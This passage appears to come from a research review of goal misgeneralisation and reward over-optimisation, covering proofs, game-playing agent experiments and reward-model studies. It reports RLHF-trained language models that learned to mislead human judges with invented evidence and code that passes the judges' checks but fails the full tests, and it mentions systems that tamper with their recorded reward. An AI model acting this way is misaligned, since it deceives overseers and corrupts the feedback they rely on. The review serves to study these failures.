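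Suppose that 1% of Alice's bookings before the pandemic involve a friend who is ill and wants a video call, and that 90% of bookings during the pandemic call for video. Booking a restaurant costs at least 0.8 in each of these cases and nothing in the others. Training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. The losses of a scheduler that always books restaurants are then

- in training, at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
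- in deployment, at least 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72

The scheduler passes in training, and in deployment it can earn no more than 0.28 out of 1.

Training would exclude this scheduler if developers could guarantee a result less than 0.008 below the best possible, because the scheduler loses at least 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 in training. If only one booking in 10,000 were distinguishing, the loss might be as small as 0.00008, and if no bookings were, even perfectly precise training could not exclude the scheduler. The theorem proves only that training can produce such a policy. It does not model inductive bias, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

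### Why minimising the worst regret helps

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of situations. In the same paper's alternative, *minimax expected regret*, an imagined adversary chooses the mixture that gives each policy its highest expected regret. The developer then looks for the policy for which that highest value is lowest.

The adversary can ignore the 99% of bookings that suit restaurants and present only friends who want video calls. The restaurant scheduler's regret is then at least 0.8. A scheduler that arranges what people want has zero regret in every mixture, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every mixture the adversary can choose, including the pandemic's, where the restaurant scheduler's regret is 0.72. The theorem holds for any proxy and any change in the mixture,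 and developers do not need to know the proxy in advance.

Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case *reward* would not work as well. If one of Alice's friends turns down every invitation, every scheduler earns zero with him. They all then have the same worst-case reward, so it can't be used to tell good schedulers from bad ones. Their regret with him is also zero, because no scheduler could have done better, so an adversary looking for regret would have no reason to choose him.

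The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the adversary can present the situations that matter, for instance in a simulator. If the simulator has no video calls, the guarantee does not cover a pandemic. Second, the reward is correct in the rare situations the adversary finds, which designers are least likely to have checked. An incorrect reward there would train the system to behave wrongly. Third, the policy can observe which situation it is in. If it cannot, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. Practical training methods only approximate the adversary, and in the paper's experiments some of them still produced agents that pursued a proxy.

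### What good behaviour cannot reveal

In the restaurant example, the wrong policy loses a little reward during training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a harder case in which it loses none. They call a set of training conditions *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both goals in every one of those conditions. The goals *diverge substantially* if, in some other condition, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is very poor for the training goal.

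Their lemma concerns a training method that might produce any system whose behaviour is optimal throughout training. If the training conditions are ambiguous between two substantially divergent goals, the method might produce a system that pursues the wrong one later. The proof uses a system that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also perfect for the intended goal, so the method might produce it. Outside training, it performs very badly on the intended goal.

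Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and makes no mistakes. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Either way, it would get every training example right. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which a system predicting the engineer's opinion would call correct.

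A trainer therefore cannot tell from a perfect record which of the two systems training produced. More examples of the same kind do not help, and neither does a separate test on code the engineer can check. To tell them apart, a test would have to include the subtle faults, and someone would need to know the right answers to grade it.

The lemma's conclusion is close to its premise. Whether it applies in practice depends almost entirely on whether real training might produce *any* of the systems with perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues call a training method "indifferent" between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The word therefore describes the developers' ignorance as much as the method. Real training has inductive biases, and a developer who understood them well enough might be able to rule out the wrong system. Evidence about a system's internal workings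 might also make this possible, because the impossibility result covers only methods that depend on behaviour.

### Whether "goal" adds anything to "shortcut"

Before researchers spoke of goal misgeneralisation, they used the term *shortcut learning* for a system's reliance on a feature that predicts the right answer only in the training data. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) describes a classifier that learned to associate rulers in photographs of tumours with cancer. It failed to predict which tumours were malignant when given more varied photographs. One could say either that it competently pursued the goal of finding rulers or that it was bad at finding cancer.

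The review also objects that researchers observe only behaviour, so they cannot show that a system has learned a goal at all. It quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, who said that "goal misgeneralisation" was perhaps a shorthand and that the system might just be following a wrong heuristic.

The review responds to the worry about inner goals by arguing that if a capable system behaves as though it has the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations are. Both formal definitions take this position, since they define a goal by what the system does. But this does not show why the word "goal" is needed rather than "shortcut".

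*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a better answer by distinguishing shortcut policies from shortcut reward functions. In Langosco and colleagues' grid, a memorised route is a shortcut policy, and it stops working when the starting square changes. A system that heads for the goal's old location from any starting square is in effect following a shortcut reward function. Someone who knows that reward function can predict the system's path from squares where it hasn't been tested. Similarly, if Alice's scheduler has the restaurant goal, we can predict that it will argue when she asks for a video call, even if she never objected to a booking during training.

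The word "goal" adds much less for the tumour classifier. Langosco and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to knowing how the environment works and a goal to the reward, but that the two are hard to separate in a system that only labels examples. The classifier does not plan or overcome obstacles to find rulers, so "shortcut" describes its failure just as well. The word "goal" becomes useful when a system can reach the same result in different ways.

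### Where misspecification ends

Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from misgeneralisation by how unintended behaviour scores on the specified reward. It scores highly under misspecification but poorly under misgeneralisation, where the system is pursuing a different goal. If the reward is a formula, researchers can apply it to the new behaviour to tell which has occurred. If the reward came from human raters, researchers may have no score to check, because nobody rated that behaviour.

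InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store remains unclassified for this reason. Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's developers, who guessed that ratings of such answers had been noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others marking it down. One could ask how the raters would have scored a polite refusal, but the answer may depend on which raters one asks and what instructions they receive. It also seems odd to use a rating that nobody gave to determine what caused the failure, since that rating had no effect on the trained model.

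One reply is to judge only the feedback that the system received. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly argues that nobody can diagnose reward hacking from a model alone, because it is a property of the model, its training reward and the true reward together. Training records would settle many cases, but not all. In the earlier example, the developer rewards Alice's scheduler for each restaurant booking she keeps. Every reward the scheduler received before the pandemic may have been deserved, so the records suggest misgeneralisation. But the same formula keeps rewarding restaurant bookings during the pandemic, which suggests misspecification.

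Friedl and colleagues' code checker can also be an example of either case, depending on when the engineer makes mistakes. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the system earns the most reward by copying the engineer, mistakes included. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every system that performs optimally in training will then copy the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes only on later code, copying is only one possible result.

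Some goals fit neither category well. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that learns to maximise the number its supervisor records as its reward. Such a system can score highly under any reward function, even a correct one, by interfering with the record. Under Langosco and colleagues' test, that high score would indicate misspecification, even though the designers had specified the right reward.

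To decide how to repair a system, developers can have its new behaviour scored by the people or the formula that would supply further feedback. The score shows whether more training would help or whether the feedback itself needs correcting first. It doesn't establish what caused the original failure, because the raters or their instructions may have changed since training, and the score may differ from the one raters would have given then.

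## Experiments with game-playing agents

The proofs about ambiguous training show that a correct reward can produce a system with the wrong goal, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training does so. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations in 2022. They used Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which software generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. The agents saw only the screen pixels, and most trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the correct reward. The researchers then changed one feature of the game and watched how the agents played without further training.

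### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

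They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying fractions of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. The reward was the same in every version, so the difference came entirely from how often training included situations where reaching the coin and reaching the end required different moves. A designer can apply this remedy only after realising that the coin's position might matter. In 2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also found that standard training produced wrong goals in simpler grid-based games.

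Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging the results over 10 training runs. The agent failed in the same way. Its score hardly changed when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it had been collecting coins only when it happened to bump into them. Modest variety in training again corrected the fault. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level.

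It is less clear what the original agent had failed to learn. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent could already move around the level, but it may also have needed to learn to recognise a coin. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether it had the wrong goal or lacked a skill depends on how quickly extra training would have taught it to do so.

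### Cheese, keys and a wall

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position during training helped, but it took more variety than in CoinRun. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably marked where the cheese was.

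One of these networks had more than one goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 block. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it.

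Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through its layers, they found that 11 of 128 channels, which are grids of numbers, tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network towards a spot they had chosen. Their control was only partial, and they found channels only for the cheese, which was the intended goal, and not for the corner.

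In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Only the proportions changed, as they might when a system moves to a new population. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

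The theorem about treating means as ends concerned a designer who mistakenly rewards a useful step toward the goal. In Keys and Chests, the designers never rewarded collecting keys, but the agent learned to pursue them anyway. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the agent could collect keys more often than it could open chests, and in training, collecting more keys reliably led to opening more chests.

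They also found that two parts of one CoinRun agent had learned different proxies for the designers' goal of getting the coin. The *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned to move right. The *critic*, which estimates future reward and is used to train the actor, had learned to value the place beside the end wall. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

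### A yellow gem or a red line

In those games, the proxy was a position or an object. To test whether an agent would follow color or shape, Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there). This counts as a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects, and its training did not distinguish between these goals.

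The 89% figure may also overstate the agent's preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, a square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking removed the line in about half of them and the gem in only about 20%. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

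Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, visible shapes and pure colours. Each training run took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and its training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several showed no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

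They attribute this to the agent receiving a picture as three separate grids, for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green grid will go to a green line but will not detect a red one well. On a plain black background, agents divided roughly evenly between a red and a green line. This choice accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore partly reflected which colour grid an agent happened to learn to use.

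Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain one result. Agents trained on a red line against black again divided about evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, although they had only one grid to learn from and so should not have differed in this way.

Rare exceptions also arose by chance. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who tests one trained system thoroughly may therefore learn little about how a copy retrained with a different random seed would behave.

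### Agents that change their own surroundings

In all of these tests, the researchers changed the game, but Shah and colleagues built two small grid worlds in which the agent's own success changes the conditions. In one, the agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Each game begins with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The best strategy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples.

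Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them, so "shields first" and "shields first while there are monsters" led to nearly the same play. Shah and colleagues then let these agents play for 200 steps. In these longer games, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. They took more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games but did not pursue shields exclusively, so their behaviour lay between the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

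The short games contained evidence about the true goal, because the agents earned points for the apples they ate and never for shields. This correct and informative feedback was not enough to teach them that goal when pursuing the wrong one lost them so few points during training.

The other grid world has no separate training period. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down, and it goes on learning for as long as it runs. The grid holds up to 10 trees. When fewer than 10 are standing, the chance of a new one appearing at each step is

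r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where n is the number still standing. With nine trees, the chance is about 29%. With one tree it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million.

At first the agent cut trees so poorly that the grid was usually full, and cutting better always earned more reward. Once it cut well, it cleared the forest in most of the 256 copies of the world. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last trees standing, and the forests recovered to between six and nine trees. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent destroyed the forest and never recovered.

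In this experiment, everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment counts as its training, and the next moment counts as its test. On that view, the agent had learned to cut trees as fast as possible when the intended goal was to cut them sustainably. That interpretation is open to question, because an agent that has never seen an empty forest has little way to know that one is a disaster, so ignorance explains the failure about as well as a wrong goal does. The agent also needed a long time to learn the sustainable strategy, which fits poorly with a definition of such failures that requires the system to be quickly teachable. The experiment is better evidence that a skilled agent can ruin the conditions it depends on, and that continued learning may correct the problem too late.

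### The misleading partner

One agent followed its partner around coloured spheres and scored well below zero when the partner visited them in the wrong order. The agent came from a project on how agents learn from one another, and Shah and colleagues did not design it to fail. In training, the partner knew the correct order and disappeared at random moments, so the agent learned to follow it and then remember the route. The designers did not reward following, but they also trained the agent to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

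Replacing the expert partner with one that always chooses a wrong sphere is closest to a change of supervision, since the partner had served as a teacher. The agent kept following the new partner even though it received its past rewards as an input, which gave it the information it needed to detect the mistake. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure and was far less harmful than following the wrong partner.

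### Predicting goals from training history

Each of the 2022 experiments tested a few changes that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict what it will pursue in new situations. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

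Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects. Then they copied each agent and trained each copy further on one of eight red or black objects. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. To test them, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

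Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have behaved erratically. Brown and Young tested this with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each object receives a score V for each agent, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 400-point lead therefore means that the agent should choose A about 91% of the time. The scores fit only if the choices are consistent with one another. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 for a cross over a ring and 2 to 1 for the ring over a diamond, they must be 6 to 1 for the cross over the diamond.

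Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest, with an average accuracy of 89.73%. That average excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze. The agents' choices in unfamiliar situations therefore mostly followed a consistent ranking. This supports saying that the agents learned a goal in the behavioural sense, although a network that simply responds more strongly to crosses than to rings would also produce a consistent ranking.

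The rankings also depended on what the agents had learned earlier. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents, whether or not the two training objects shared a feature. In a real product, a goal learned early in training could survive later training that never rewards it and reappear when conditions change.

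Early goals could also prevent later ones from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Going to red things already earned the reward, so the second stage of training taught it little about the new shape and instead strengthened its preference for red. Reversing the order of two training objects that shared a feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

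Brown and Young then built a method for predicting these preferences, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent with just 10 numbers, one for each colour and shape, though the network itself has 4.8 million adjustable values. The 10 numbers determine a value v for every object. If the maze contains only that object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

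The method simulates training by adjusting the 10 numbers step by step to make the agent more likely to reach its training object. A fixed table of weights, the same for every agent, determines how fast each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features. A simulated second stage of training starts from the numbers left by the first, so earlier goals can persist.

The published weights can be used for a worked example. Suppose each simulated stage runs until the values stop changing, and the agent then encounters two objects, one with the training object's shape and the other with its colour.

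| Training object | Reaches same shape, new colour | Reaches same colour, new shape | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross, 56% | Red diamond, 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, 29% | Red cross, 35% | 36% |

Shape has a large lead over colour after training on a cross, but colour has a slight lead after training on a diamond. The real agents differed in the same direction. The one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

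Across all 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs. The figure was 79.03% when Brown and Young compared only the games in which the agent reached one of the two objects. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% on the broader measure, so the earlier history mattered. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 87.10%, so the order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation. The method also made useful predictions for two-stage agents when Brown and Young had fitted it only to one-stage agents.

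These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one simple game. Brown and Young also used a single random seed for each agent. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse a preference. The apparent effect of training history in an individual agent could therefore be partly luck, though luck is less likely to explain patterns across dozens of agents.

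### Why shape in one maze and colour in another

On average, Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the 2022 maze agent usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. One likely reason is that shapes were easier to see in Brown and Young's mazes, where each square was 16 pixels wide, enough to show a rough cross or ring. In the largest 2022 mazes, a whole object covered one to four coloured pixels, so the agent had little shape to learn.

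Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line after the researchers made the shapes clear. The coding of colours probably contributed. The yellow gem appeared in both of the colour grids that had shown the yellow training line, while the red line appeared in only one. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a single grid. The networks also differed in design. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of image-processing networks to classify by shape, but the 2022 agents used image-processing networks too.

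The disagreement is unresolved because none of these experiments varied object size, colour and the network separately. It may also arise partly from asking about "shape" and "colour" in general, when the feature an agent favours seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours. Brown and Young's own agents favoured colour after training on a red diamond, but black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence of any training feature.

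### Possible, but how common?

In most of these experiments, the researchers changed a feature that had never varied in training and reported the cases in which the agent went wrong, so the results don't show how common the failure is. The partner-following agent is the main exception.

Other work suggests that agents commonly learn shortcuts even in environments that were not designed to encourage them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined agents trained on the ordinary version of Pong, a table-tennis game. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.6%. A trained agent easily beat the opponent, but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. Maps of the parts of the picture that influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked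 like a sensible strategy. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that agents performed much worse on simplified versions of familiar Atari games, across several training algorithms and network designs, while people showed no such drop.

This is evidence that shortcuts are common, but it doesn't show that wrong goals are common. An agent that can no longer return the ball has lost a skill and isn't competently pursuing another goal. A low score alone doesn't distinguish a lost skill from a wrong goal, which is the problem the test for telling agents from devices is meant to solve.

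Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be weak and speculative. All the examples came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems, and Hadshar found no case of real-world harm. Hadshar also considered some of the changes between training and testing very crude. Hadshar's example of this confuses CoinRun with the cheese maze, but the criticism applies to both, since few developers would train a product with the target always in one place. Hadshar added that a system with a badly wrong goal often performs badly, in which case nobody is likely to deploy it. Hadshar suggested that the evidence may be weak because wrong goals will never affect AI systems to a harmful degree, or because they will do so only once systems pursue goals more consistently than those of 2023 did.

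Brown and Young's work answers part of this criticism. They tested every pair of their objects instead of selecting a few revealing ones, and found orderly preferences that they could largely predict from training. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as a few oddities. Mini and colleagues' work on the cheese maze, published in the same year as the review, also weakens its objection that researchers can observe only behaviour.

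The complaints about realism and harm still apply to the 2026 experiments, which took place in small mazes with coloured shapes. The experiments also don't measure how often agents learn the wrong goal. When an agent trained on a red cross must choose between a blue cross and a red diamond, neither choice is wrong, because the designers never said which feature they cared about. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for an estimate of how many of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they change. To produce that estimate, researchers would have to decide on the intended goal first, then vary many such features without selecting those likely to cause trouble.

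## Experiments with language models

In the game experiments, researchers could write the correct reward as a formula. Developers of language models want good answers to almost any request, and no formula measures that. Instead, they fit a measure to human judgements and train the model to score well on it, so over-optimisation is a routine hazard.

### Turning judgements into a score

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. If the reward model gives answer A a score of r_A and answer B a score of r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

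P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and two points gives 88%. The formula works like the Elo formula for the maze agents, except that the choices come from people. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the reward model's scores to reward the language model, usually with the KL penalty that keeps it close to its original behaviour.

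A single score has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and everything else that people care about in an answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore earn the same score. They find the same weakness in newer methods that replace human raters. A model trained with an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, and an automatic check of the final answer does not assess how the model reached it.

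### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation with real people is expensive, because every new set of answers needs new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

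They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the distance d, which is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R then followed two simple curves:

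best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α measures how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the gold score is 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each n corresponds to one point on the curve.

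| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score is the number of standard deviations above the original model's average. With these values, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a lower gold score than choosing among 10, although the proxy score is higher.

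Gao and colleagues' formulas fitted the real curves well. They chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model five times as large started from better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

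If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising instead of falling after its peak. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, in which the proxy inaccurately scores answers unlike those in its training data.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the highest proxy score went to "A sponge". With 100, it went to an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. With 30,000, it went to a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so it rated a worse answer above the riddle's usual solution. The gold model is only an imitation of human raters. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, and they don't include any further gap between the labels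 and what people want.

### How much feedback moves the peak

A developer who knows that such a peak exists still needs to know where it lies for a given amount of feedback. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original model cannot exceed

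σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, no matter how the developer trains the proxy.

Because of the logarithm, each additional comparison raises the ceiling by less than the one before. If σ = 1 and p = 1, the ceiling is 3.77 with 600 comparisons and 5.16 with 300,000, so 500 times as much feedback raises it by only 37%. To use twice the KL divergence, a developer needs roughly the square of the original number of comparisons.

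Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact √(log M) formula. The rule still fit fairly well when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

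The ceiling limits the possible gain, but it doesn't predict how far the true score falls once a developer optimizes too far. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they leave human preferences and actual training of the language model to future work.

### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did use people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

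In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one built from general ratings of chatbot answers and one from ratings of arguments in this kind of task. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of a problem's unit tests, short checks that run a program on a known input. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study judged programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

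They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the model's training. In all three versions, they approved more of the answers from after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed.

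| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the result.

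Like the original, the trained reading model invented evidence, but its inventions were more plausible and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read after training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The original program immediately failed the judges' own tests, but the trained model's program passed all of them.

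Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness was not the cause. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the version, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The fault therefore lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning as such.

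This is a clear case of goal misspecification. A developer could easily miss it because the programming reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the judges agreed with each other (0.63). By that standard, it was an excellent proxy for human approval. However, the models had only about 7 billion parameters, the judges worked under time pressure, and the programming result comes from 10 students and is barely statistically significant. Experts with more time might catch more of the errors, but much of the feedback used in training comes from people with less time than these judges had.

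The study also tested a detector that reads a network's internal activity. The detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. A method that works on planted faults may therefore miss those that ordinary training produces.

### A redundant question and a helpful thief's guide

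A user can also give a language model a goal without human feedback, by putting a few examples into the prompt. The model then continues the pattern without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, 10 examples of conversations about sums such as x + y − 3. In each one, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer.

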